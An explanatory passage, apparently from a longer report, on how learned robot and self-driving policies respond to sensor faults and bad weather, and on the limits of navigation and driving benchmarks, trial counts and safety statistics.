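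The team placed moving obstacles along routes of 10 to 20 m. In simulation, successful runs fell from 23 out of 30 to 19. On a physical humanoid robot with a wheeled base, they fell from seven out of ten to five. A drop of two runs in ten could easily be chance, though a simpler system with the same planner also succeeded less often, by similar amounts, in both settings.

Falco handled obstacle avoidance here, and it reacts to where obstacles are without predicting where they will be. Wang and colleagues report that it has difficulty evading fast obstacles on random courses. The learned part also has a weakness, because a detour around a person can take the robot off the photographed route, where the camera image no longer matches any of the photographs and the robot has to work out its position again. Processing one camera frame takes about 0.16 s in total, during which a person walking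 at 1.5 m/s moves about 24 cm.

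## What does a policy do when a sensor fails or the weather changes?

A policy normally keeps issuing commands when its sensors fail. A neural network is a fixed series of arithmetic steps, so it produces an output for any list of numbers, including a list of zeros. The last layer usually limits that output to the range the motors accept, so a steering command computed from a dead camera looks like any other.

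*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports a test in which an end-to-end driving model was given blank camera images. With normal images, the model's planned paths were on average 0.59 m from the path the recorded car had taken, and the collision rate was 0.09 per cent. With blank images, the model still planned paths, but their average error was 2.76 m and the collision rate was 1.83 per cent, about twenty times as high. The great majority of these paths were still counted as collision-free. The test used recorded drives, so a bad path never changed what happened next, and a car on a quiet road can go some way without hitting anything even if its steering is wrong.

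### Seven ways a reading can be wrong

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, and its policy has learned to brake when the lidar measures a distance of 1 m. The table shows how seven common faults would affect the robot.

| Fault | What reaches the network | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | A filler value, often zero or the maximum range | With the maximum range, the robot drives on as if the way were clear |
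| Frozen value | The same distance, say 4 m, in every cycle | The robot never brakes |
| Constant bias | Every distance 0.5 m too long | The robot brakes half a metre late |
| Noise | Distances scattered around the true one | The robot brakes early or late, and may jerk |
| Delay | The correct distance from 0.3 s ago | The robot brakes 0.3 m late |
| Miscalibration | Correct distances in wrong directions | If the lidar has turned by 2 degrees, a doorpost 10 m away appears 35 cm from its true place |
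| False return | A short distance where there is only air | The robot brakes or swerves for nothing |

Most of these faults deliver numbers that the network could have received in training. A lidar stuck at 4 m gives the same reading as a working one on a robot standing 4 m from a wall, and a lidar that reads half a metre too long gives the same distances as a working one half a metre further back. A policy that uses only the current scan has to respond to the false situation as it would to the real one. A policy that also has memory and wheel speeds could detect the stuck reading, because the distance shouldn't stay at 4 m while the wheels turn, but it will only use this information if training made it useful.

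Sensor noise can disrupt a navigation system mainly by causing errors in the processing steps before the learned part. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) describes a system that uses a colour camera and a depth sensor. One test added random noise to the depth readings, with a standard deviation of $0.05z^2$ at distance $z$, which is 5 cm at 1 m and 80 cm at 4 m if $z$ is in metres. The system failed, and the paper attributes the failure to the hand-designed geometry that converts depth readings into an overhead map.

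### Obvious faults and plausible ones

A camera that stops sending frames is easy to catch, because ordinary software can check when the last frame arrived. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, built such a check into the controller of a simulated racing car. Two hand-designed controllers each propose a steering angle and a speed. One follows the racing line and the other steers for gaps between obstacles. A policy trained with PPO chooses only a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the car carries out the mixture

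$$u=(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{line}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{gap}}.$$

Hand-written code stops the car if an input is older than a set limit, or if the clearance ahead is too small.

The age limit catches a lidar that stops sending data. It would miss a lidar that resends its last scan under a new timestamp, or one that adds half a metre to every distance. The clearance rule doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on the same lidar. If every reading is half a metre too long, the emergency stop begins half a metre too close to the obstacle.

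False short returns cause the opposite problem. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel give the policy one number for the clearance ahead, which can be either the shortest distance in the forward part of the scan or a low percentile of those distances. With the shortest distance, a single false return changes the policy's input. A low percentile ignores isolated false returns, but it could also ignore a thin post. (False altitude readings have been a problem for Amazon's delivery drones, whose crashes are covered in a separate section.) A timer is not enough to catch a plausible wrong reading while the robot is moving, and the section on when to trust a policy covers methods for doing so.

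### Two earlier benchmarks

Researchers have since moved on from the policies in these two benchmarks, but the experiments are still useful because each isolates one kind of fault.

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) trained policies in simulated apartments with clean camera images, using a variant of PPO, and then tested them with degraded images. The robot had a position sensor and had to stop within 0.2 m of a given point. It succeeded in 98.8 per cent of episodes with clean images. At the worst severity, success fell to 94.4 per cent in low light, 75.9 per cent with the camera out of focus, 67.4 per cent with grainy images, and 33.6 per cent with simulated dirt or water on the lens. With the camera out of focus, the robot also bumped into things more often, and the average number of blocked moves per episode rose from 2.6 to 14.6.

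Dirt on the lens lowered the navigation policy's performance by 65 percentage points, while low light lowered it by about four. When the team ran an object detector on similar simulated images, low light degraded its performance slightly more than dirt did, so tests of image recognition would not have predicted which problem was worse for the policy.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained a version with a depth sensor, which they left undamaged. This robot succeeded in 98.9 per cent of episodes with dirt on the colour camera, and in at least 89 per cent with every camera fault tested. The result shows how much a working second sensor can help, but real mud could easily cover both sensors. When one of the robot's two turning commands stopped working, success fell to 20.6 per cent with or without the depth sensor.

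Training on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised the success rate from 42 to 72 per cent when the field of view was narrowed, but lowered it from 34 to 24 per cent when there was dirt on the lens.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of including sensor faults in training. A simulated robot had 50 steps to reach a goal in a 10 by 10 metre maze with fixed obstacles. Each episode had a square zone somewhere in the maze where the camera image went black or the lidar distances had random errors of up to 5 m.

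The table shows 100 runs each for two lidar policies trained with PPO, one without faults and one with fault zones 3 m across. The tests with faults used zones 7 m across, which cover about half the maze.

| Training | Test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean | Faulty | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Faulty | Clean | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 49 | 51 | 0 |

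In the faulty zones, the policy trained without faults often made the robot stop and wait, while the policy trained with faults kept it moving. The fault-trained policy reached the goal nearly twice as often, but it also crashed about twice as often, and it crashed more even when the lidar worked perfectly. Over repeated evaluations, training with faults raised PPO's success rate in the large fault zones from 35.2 to 54.0 per cent and lowered its success rate without faults from 83.0 to 68.0 per cent. With TD3, another deep reinforcement learning algorithm, training on the small fault zones lowered success in every test.

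The reward explains much of the risky driving. The robot earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for crashing, and lost one fiftieth of a point for every other step. A robot that waited out all 50 steps therefore lost about as much as one that crashed, so even a small chance of reaching the goal made driving blind score better on average than waiting. A larger crash penalty would presumably have made waiting more attractive. Wisniewski and colleagues call the risky behaviour unacceptable for safety-critical use, even though it raises the success rate.

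The camera tests compared PPO with DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its surroundings will change and keeps a memory of what it has observed. On clean images, with the goal always in the centre, DreamerV3 succeeded in 90.8 per cent of runs and PPO in 71.6. A blackout zone 3 m across cut DreamerV3's success rate to 73.2 per cent. Training with blackouts raised that to 80.6 but lowered its success rate on clean images by about four points. PPO trained the same way reached 69.2 per cent with the blackout and 71.0 without. DreamerV3's gain from blackout training, 73.2 to 80.6 per cent, is only slightly larger than the standard error of the lower figure, so it may be partly luck.

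Wisniewski and colleagues then removed the obstacles and put the goal inside the blackout zone. PPO's successes fell from 100 out of 100 runs to 5, because the robot stopped when the image went black. After training with blackouts, it reached the goal 75 times, but the plotted paths show it circling in the dark until it came across the goal, which only works in an empty room.

### What weather does to each sensor

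Weather causes several of the faults in the table at once. Fog droplets scatter light out of a lidar beam on the way to an object and back. If the fog scatters a fraction $\beta$ of the light per metre, the returning energy at distance $d$ falls by a factor of $e^{-2\beta d}$ compared with clear air. In fog where a person can see about 100 m, $\beta$ is roughly 0.03, and an object 50 m away returns about 5 per cent of its usual signal. The lidar may then miss the object, which amounts to dropout. Droplets close to the sensor produce false returns by reflecting some light straight back. Rain and airborne dust do the same, though dust tends to come in patches.

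Light from an object crosses the fog only once on its way to a camera, so contrast falls as $e^{-\beta d}$, to about 22 per cent at 50 m in the same fog. Low sun can also saturate part of the image, drops on the lens distort and blur it, and a wet road reflects the sky and other cars. US regulators have investigated how Tesla's camera-based driving system copes with poor visibility.

Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. The long wavelength also limits detail. An antenna's narrowest beam has an angular width, in radians, of about the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 cm across, that is about 0.04 radians, which spans 2 m at 50 m. The reflections from a pedestrian and a parked car beside them may therefore merge into one, unless the person's movement separates them.

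### A real car in rain, mud and sun

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested steering in bad conditions on a full-size Volkswagen. The car drove at 20 km/h along 450 m of public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. A network trained to imitate human drivers steered it using camera images.

The team tested the network on the route three times in each condition. It completed all three runs in normal conditions. On a wet road it completed one run, had a collision in another and left the road in the third. With mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare, it completed none of the nine runs. All three glare runs ended in collisions, two of them less than 15 per cent of the way along the route.

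Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network after adding one artificially distorted copy of each training image, using effects such as blur, noise, rain and glare. The retrained network completed every run in every condition, and it also stayed slightly closer to the normal path in good weather. Three runs per condition is a small sample, and the network was trained and tested on the same street, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement from none out of nine runs completed to nine out of nine.

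The wet road's appearance, rather than lost grip, probably caused the earlier failures. Retraining changed only how the network responded to images, and afterwards the car completed all three wet runs at the same speed.

Simulated weather did not reliably predict how the original network would perform in real weather. The network had completed a shorter stretch of the street with the strongest simulated raindrops added to its live camera feed, but it failed all three runs with real raindrops. It failed with both simulated and real glare.

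For comparison, the same team tested a hand-written lidar system with no learned navigation policy. They simulated rain and fog in the live scans by deleting points, with distant points more likely to be deleted, and adding false returns near the car. On recorded data, the system kept an average of 91 per cent of its detections in simulated rain and 77 per cent in simulated fog. On the road, the car failed at all three strengths of simulated rain and fog, usually by collision. The team noticed parked vehicles vanishing and reappearing between scans. This would give the planner a different set of obstacles each time, which a high average detection rate doesn't show.

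### Wet roads and gusts

Weather can also change how the machine moves, even when every sensor works. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. It needs about 14 m to stop in the dry and 24 m in the wet, not counting reaction time. On the wet road, it is still travelling at about 33 km/h at the point where it would have stopped in the dry. A policy trained only on dry roads will brake too late, and its camera image doesn't directly measure grip.

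For a small drone, the force of a gust grows with the square of the air speed. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, model it as

$$F=\tfrac12\rho\,C_dA\,v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air, $C_dA$ describes the drone's size and shape, and $v$ is the speed of the air relative to the drone. With their values, a 3.5 m/s wind pushes a hovering 50-gram drone with 0.09 N, about 18 per cent of its weight. Doubling the wind to 7 m/s raises that to 73 per cent, and the drone has to lean by about 36 degrees just to stay in place.

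Habel and colleagues flew such a drone through gates indoors, with fans supplying the wind. A PPO policy received the drone's motion and the position of the next gate, but no wind measurement, and returned a desired velocity. A hand-designed controller then set the motors to follow it. The team compared two of these controllers, with the policy designed and trained the same way for both. PID, the drone's standard controller, corrects errors after they appear in the drone's motion. INDI measures the drone's acceleration and adjusts thrust based on the difference between the target and measured acceleration, so it starts correcting for a gust before the drone has drifted far. The table gives completed flights out of ten.

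| Conditions | PID | INDI |
|---|---|---|
| No wind | 9 | 10 |
| Four fixed fans | 0 | 10 |
| One fan following the drone | 6 | 10 |
| One fan following, one gate moving | 0 | 9 |

The hand-designed part thus determined whether a learned navigator could cope with wind. Even in completed flights, the INDI version hit gate frames three times in 60 scheduled passes with the fixed fans and five times in 40 in the last test. The drone also relied on a motion-capture system in the room for its position and a computer on the ground to run the policy, help it would lack outdoors.

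### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps if it keeps working when the other fails and the network can use it alone. Designers can prepare the network to work with one sensor by switching sensors off at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes an object detector trained this way, which kept 88 per cent of its normal overall score without camera images and 80 per cent without lidar. These scores measure only detection, so they do not show how well a car would drive with a sensor missing.

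*Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) reports on a flight policy that lost camera coverage during a run. The policy succeeded in 74 per cent of runs and collided in 15 per cent with two cameras fitted, compared with 92 per cent and 5 per cent with four. In one physical trial, the drone stopped moving forward, turned about 180 degrees to point a working camera at the target, and flew on.

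Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, switched off sensors on a simulated ground robot with two cameras, a lidar, a touch sensor and a signal giving the direction of the goal. The robot had 12 seconds to cross an arena with 20 obstacles. Each network controlling the robot had learned by imitating a classical planner. One network copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, while MobileNet and EfficientNet are standard image networks. The table shows the percentage of successful runs out of 500, with the average number of collisions per run in brackets.

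| Network | All working | Lidar off | Cameras off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly network, trained with lidar | 96.6 (2.3) | 83.8 (19.3) | 64.6 (40.1) | 45.2 (80.5) |
| Fly network, never had lidar | – | 95.2 (2.0) | – | 53.4 (13.9) |
| MobileNet | 86.6 (7.7) | 83.8 (8.6) | 56.6 (65.3) | 41.2 (219.9) |
| EfficientNet | 85.2 (8.3) | 84.2 (8.6) | 44.6 (47.4) | 36.0 (67.7) |

A run counted as a success if the robot ended within 0.8 m of the goal, even if it had hit things on the way, so a robot without cameras or lidar could still succeed 45 per cent of the time. Collision counts rose much faster than the success rate fell, and they would matter more in a warehouse.

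The lidar raised the fly network's success by 19 points and halved its collisions when the cameras were off. But when the lidar was off and the cameras were on, the network did worse than the version trained without a lidar, and collided nearly ten times as often. It had come to depend on the lidar, which had always worked during training. The lidar encoding may have made this worse. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi encode a distance of $r$ metres as $1-r/8$, so zero means that nothing is within range. If software fills a missing scan with zeros, the network receives the same input as in an empty arena.

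Short outages did less harm. When both cameras cut out for two seconds out of every four and the lidar stayed on, the fly network still succeeded in 89.6 per cent of runs, with 9.3 collisions on average.

Losing one camera affected the two networks in opposite ways, which their design gave no reason to expect. With the lidar on, the fly network succeeded in 73.4 per cent of runs without its left camera and 91.6 per cent without its right. MobileNet did better without its left camera, at 85.4 per cent, than without its right, at 62.6 per cent. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi could not explain the difference, and they trained each network only once, so another training run might give a different pattern.

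A policy can also fail when one sensor works but another delivers misleading data. In an arena with unfamiliar, realistic textures, MobileNet and EfficientNet never reached the goal, even with a perfect lidar. With both cameras switched off, they had reached it about half the time. They did worse with unfamiliar images than with none, probably because their training had included missing images but not these textures.

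In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) artificially damaged camera images and lidar scans and trained two networks to estimate how unreliable each part was. Their driving network gives less weight to the parts estimated to be less reliable, so it can ignore a patch of mud and still use the rest of the picture. They compared it in the CARLA driving simulator with TransFuser, an established network that combines camera and lidar data without such estimates, and with a simple design that always gives both sensors equal weight. The measure was the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each traffic violation or collision.

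| Network | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| With reliability estimates | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A network that used only the damaged camera scored 18.4, so adding a working lidar and weighting the two equally did not help. Because scores varied by about six points between runs, the lidar may not have done any harm either. The reliability estimates clearly helped, but the test faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, and even the best score was less than half the maximum.

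The estimates rose to about 37 times their normal level when the camera signal was lost, but to only 1.1 times when the colours shifted. Tao and colleagues say it would take further driving tests to find out whether the colour shift matters for planning.

Redundant sensors help less when one cause can disable several of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail for 1 per cent of driving time. If the failures are independent, both are out together for 0.01 per cent of the time. If fog disables both at once and causes half of each sensor's failures, both are out for at least 0.5 per cent of the time, fifty times as long. Road spray, the failure of a shared power supply or a knock to a shared mounting can have the same effect. Adding radar helps in fog, where a second camera would add little.

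Tao and colleagues tested with both sensors damaged, but for each route they drew the camera fault and the lidar fault independently of each other. This does not quite reproduce real fog, which would hide the same distant car from both sensors. When a sensor's whole signal is lost, their reliability estimates can no longer be used to find usable parts, and they suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy.

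## How much do benchmark scores and trial runs prove?

Whoever designs a test decides which faults occur together, how fast the obstacles move and what counts as a crash, and each of these choices affects the score. The number of runs matters too, because a robot that collides in one run out of ten can still get through 20 runs without a collision.

### What each measure leaves out

Researchers usually report a *success rate*, the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision. This measure treats hitting someone at full speed and waiting until time runs out as the same failure. A *collision rate* separates the two, but a robot that never moves has a collision rate of zero. When Wisniewski and colleagues tested policies in a maze using a faulty lidar, the policy trained without faults had a lower collision rate, because it often stopped and waited,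 but the policy trained with faults had a higher success rate.

Papers normally average the *time to goal*, or the path length, over successful runs only. *Dynamically Feasible Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy for Robot Navigation* (2020) did this for three planners in a dense crowd. An ordinary DRL policy had the shortest average path, 11.6 m, but succeeded in only 31 per cent of trials. The paper's own method averaged 12.2 m and succeeded in 40 per cent. If a planner fails the runs that need a detour, excluding those runs shortens its average path.

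Road testers often measure *interventions per distance*, or how often a safety driver takes over. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 10 miles in city centres and one per 1,000 miles on motorways. If a tenth of its driving is in cities, it averages about 92 miles per takeover. If only a hundredth is, the same software averages about 500 miles. A nervous safety driver also takes over more often than a relaxed one, and the road test doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

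### BARN and DynaBARN

Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, introduced BARN, a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses, because researchers had been comparing navigation systems in one or two hand-picked environments. An annual competition now uses it to compare systems on one type of wheeled robot, which has a lidar and a top speed of 2 m/s. Each system drives ten times through each of 50 unpublished courses. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, who organise the competition, a successful run that takes time $T$ scores

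$$s=\frac{T_0}{\mathrm{clip}(T,\,2T_0,\,8T_0)},$$

where $T_0$ is the time the shortest path would take at top speed. The clipping treats any time below $2T_0$ as $2T_0$ and any time above $8T_0$ as $8T_0$, so a success scores between 0.125 and 0.5. A failed run scores zero. A slow robot that completes every course can therefore get the same average, 0.125, as a fast one that crashes in three runs out of four.

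This weighting can rank a less reliable planner above a more reliable one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, tested planners on BARN courses about 10 m long. The dynamic window approach, a classical planner, succeeded in 82 per cent of runs and took 35.6 s on average. A DRL policy succeeded in 65 per cent and took 7.5 s. Those averages would give the classical planner a BARN score of about 0.12 and the DRL policy about 0.33, although the policy failed about twice as often.

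IN2BOT, the team from the Beijing Institute of Technology that won the 2026 competition, scored 0.4975 in simulation. The maximum is 0.5 per run, so at most two of its 500 runs failed. The finals used three courses built from cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance. The organisers had made these courses harder than in earlier years. Official results counted only a team's best three runs on each course, so IN2BOT was credited with seven successes out of nine, though it had made 18 attempts. The runner-up, EW-Glab, also succeeded seven times in 18 attempts, but its official result was five out of nine because five of its successes came on the same course and only three of those counted. It had no success on the third course, where wireless interference kept the team from connecting to its robot for most of the session. The four finalists succeeded in only one of their 12 first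 attempts, which they had to make before tuning their software to the course.

All the finalists in 2025 and 2026 used classical planners, so classical planners can also do much worse outside simulation. The competition therefore offers little recent evidence of how learned policies perform on physical robots. A Korean team that had won in 2024 with imitation learning entered a policy trained by reinforcement learning in 2025. The policy scored 0.4611 in simulation, but Xiao and colleagues report that illness kept the team out of the finals.

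DynaBARN adds moving obstacles, and its only built-in measure is success rate, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023). The competition also tested systems on DynaBARN courses, using its own score, but didn't count the results in the ranking. In 2025 the Korean team's policy scored highest, at 0.1125, and four of the eight systems evaluated scored zero. Few teams had prepared for moving obstacles. In 2026 the organisers made this part optional, and only one team scored above zero, with 0.1236. They have now dropped moving obstacles for the foreseeable future, so good results in this competition won't show how well a robot avoids people.

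*Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports that two learned planners succeeded in 31 and 22.5 per cent of 120 trials on the DynaBARN benchmark, or 37 and 27 trials. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### Driving benchmarks

In an *open-loop* test, a driving model proposes a path from recorded sensor data, and researchers compare that path with the one the driver took. The model never has to recover from its own mistakes. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the model's commands, so a small steering error changes the next camera image.

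Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end systems, runs in the CARLA simulator. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes its 220 routes as about 150 m long, with one dangerous situation each, in towns that the models have already met in training. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for its main measure, the driving score:

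$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RC}_i\prod_j p_{ij}.$$

$\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each offence multiplies it by a penalty factor $p_{ij}$: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian but completes the route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without an offence. The success rate, which counts only routes completed without any offence, is the better guide to safety.

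*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reran eight models on the full benchmark. The table shows six of them. PDM-Lite and CaRL get information about their surroundings directly from the simulator, so they need no perception.

| Model | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Time standing still (%) | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 96.6 | 91.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
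| TFv6 (end-to-end) | 94.5 | 85.9 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| SimLingo (end-to-end) | 87.7 | 71.2 | 32.2 | 31.7 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 81.8 | 57.3 | 24.8 | 22.8 |
| VAD (end-to-end) | 46.2 | 17.9 | 47.6 | 46.0 |
| UniAD (end-to-end) | 37.6 | 11.0 | 45.7 | 39.3 |

TFv6 has a driving score close to the maximum, but it failed about one route in seven, and each route is only 150 m long. That is about one failure per kilometre. The routes are all built around hazards, though, so TFv6 would not necessarily fail that often in ordinary driving.

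The last two columns are almost identical because of a flaw in the comfort score. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and checks each for harsh acceleration, braking or turning. A stationary car passes every check, and programming errors made most segments with a moving car fail. Across the eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. It fell to 0.06 after Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored comfort per stretch of road instead of per second.

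They also found that the benchmark's standard control software sometimes replaced a model's steering with its own, which aimed at the next point on the route. They switched this off and tested two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, on ten of the benchmark's routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. A dummy controller with no sensors, which drove towards the next point at a constant 5 m/s, scored 49 on the same routes, only slightly below both models' standard scores.

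Newer benchmarks include less familiar situations. *BLUE* (2026) describes one called Fail2Drive, which has 100 standard routes and 100 rare and difficult ones.

### Traffic that can't react

The simulator nuPlan is based on more than 1,300 hours of real driving. *Closing the Loop* (2025) explains that nuPlan can either replay the recorded movements of other road users or control those users with a simple driver model. Replay gives every planner the same test, but the results become misleading once the tested car departs from what the recorded car did.

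Suppose the recorded car drove at 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. In the test, the policy notices a child near the kerb and slows to 6 m/s. The replayed car behind keeps going at 10 m/s and hits it in under four seconds. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, but the collision still counts against the policy, even though slowing down was sensible. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If another driver slowed down to let the recorded car merge, the replayed driver will slow down for the policy too, however badly it merges.

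Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, tested how replayed traffic affects the collision counts of four end-to-end models. They rebuilt recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and ran 656 episodes twice, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. With the braking vehicles, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were replayed vehicles hitting the tested car from behind, and few followed hard braking. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues conclude that replay hides some at-fault collisions, but by their own analysis the rise could be due to chance.

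Reactive traffic can also distort scores. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the reinforcement-learning policy in the table above, also tested the recorded human driver's own path in nuPlan. The same path scored 93.5 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 80.3 with reactive traffic, probably because the simulated cars moved differently from the real ones and a fixed path cannot adjust to them. A hand-written planner called PDM-Closed scored over 92 in both settings. It extends the driver model that controls nuPlan's reactive cars, which may help it drive among them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces that driver model with agents that learned from data, but someone then has to check how closely those agents resemble real drivers.

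### Simulated people, sensors and weather

*FLUX* (2026) criticises existing robot benchmarks for using pedestrians that wander at random, follow scripts, or cooperate perfectly under the classical planner ORCA. The choice of pedestrian model can greatly change a result. Li and colleagues tested how several pedestrian models responded to changes in a car's driving. When pedestrians behaved like particles pushed apart by forces, 22.5 per cent of tests ended in a collision. Adding ORCA cut this to 10 per cent, and with their own model it was 0.8 per cent.

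The model uses recordings of real crossings to estimate the chance that a person steps off the kerb, given the gap in traffic, the waiting time and other factors. So few cars gave way in the recordings that the team had to assume how much this affects the chance of crossing. The modelled pedestrians also reacted in every test, which people looking at a phone do not do. A lower collision rate therefore does not show that the model is the most realistic in every respect.

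Errors in simulated images affect learned perception. UniAD's score for detecting objects was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on AETHER's reconstructions of the same drives. A model might therefore crash in the simulator because the images are poor. Li and colleagues flag the moments when the car has moved or turned too far from the recorded route for the images to be reliable, and 36 per cent of the at-fault collisions happened at such moments. A model can also perform better in simulation than in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues' steering network coped with simulated raindrops but failed with real ones.

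Waymo's post about its Genie-based simulator, the Waymo World Model, shows examples with snow, floods, a tornado and an elephant. Waymo says engineers can rerun a real drive along a different route to find out what would have happened. It also says the model stays realistic where reconstruction methods break down, but the post includes no measurements of this. Waymo could compare the Driver's decisions on a recorded drive with its decisions on a generated copy, but not for the tornado, because it has no recording of one. The post also doesn't mention radar, the sensor that works best in fog, and none of its examples shows a broken sensor.

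### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has the same probability $p$ of a collision in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 20 runs without a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is about 14 per cent. After 30 runs, it is about 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent collision rate, a warehouse robot that makes 200 trips a day would have 20 collisions a day. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a collision.

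Xu and colleagues tested each policy on a physical robot three times in each of three places. A policy trained on 250 simulated courses succeeded in all nine runs, and one trained on 50 courses succeeded in two. That is good evidence that the first policy was better, but its true failure rate could still have been as high as 28 per cent.

The runs also have to be independent. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of each of two controllers on one simulated route. PDM-Lite, a hand-written controller, drove at exactly the same speeds every time, so its second and third runs added no information. The speeds of a policy trained by reinforcement learning varied by about 3 m/s between runs, so a single run could be misleading.

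A bound on the failure rate applies only to situations like those in the test. Two failures in 500 independent runs would give a bound of about 1.3 per cent, and IN2BOT did at least that well on the simulated BARN courses. It then failed 11 of its 18 attempts on the cardboard courses.

The same calculation works for road deaths. If deaths occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $M$ miles is $e^{-\lambda M}$, and the 95 per cent upper bound on $\lambda$ is again about $3/M$. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one per 100 million. A fleet with half that death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so fleets can be compared on them after fewer miles,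 and Waymo's crash rates are based on them.

All those miles would have to come from the same system. If a fleet covers 300 million miles without a death but uses six software versions in turn, for 50 million miles each, the current version's own miles only show that its death rate is below six per 100 million miles. The earlier miles are still some evidence if the versions are similar, but retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations where the engineers intended no change. Moving to a new city also weakens the inference. If a fleet has only driven in dry places, its record contains no information about snow, however many miles it has covered. Methods such as adaptive stress testing search for failures directly and can find them in far fewer runs, but they do not give a crash rate.

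### Why papers can't be ranked against each other

The table shows four success rates for learned planners among moving obstacles.

| Test | Obstacles | Obstacle speed (m/s) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deowan and Kelasidi, underwater, moderate settings | up to 8 fixed and 9 moving | 0.2–1.5 | 83 |
| RUMOR without acceleration limits, exact positions | 12, most of them moving | up to 0.7 | 82 |
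| Xu and colleagues, random boxes | 10–15 | 1.0–1.5 | 52 |
| *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points*, DynaBARN | 5–20 | 0.5–2.0 | 31 |

The planners were tested under different conditions, so we can't conclude that the first is the best. The underwater robot's sonar reaches 12 m, and RUMOR got exact obstacle positions from the simulator. Xu and colleagues capped their lidar at 5 m and their policy at five commands a second. The robots' size, top speed and braking also differ, as do the time limits.

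A change in how the obstacles move can move a network from first place to last. Xu and colleagues compared four types of network that each received the last four observations. When boxes moved in random directions, the Transformer came first with 52 per cent. When the robot had to time its passage between two moving walls, the Transformer came last with 33 per cent, and a recurrent network came first with 82 per cent.

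A fair comparison tests both policies on the same robot, with the same sensors, in the same published scenes. Its report should state the obstacles' speeds and whether they react to the robot. It should count arrivals, collisions and timeouts separately, give the speed of each impact, and state how many different scenes and training runs the figures cover. It should also disclose any tuning between attempts and any other software that could change the policy's commands. It should include the score of a trivial controller, such as the blind one that nearly matched UniAD.

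## What do recalls and investigations of self-driving cars show?

Recalls and crash investigations record failures that benchmark designers did not select. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its product must report the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit.

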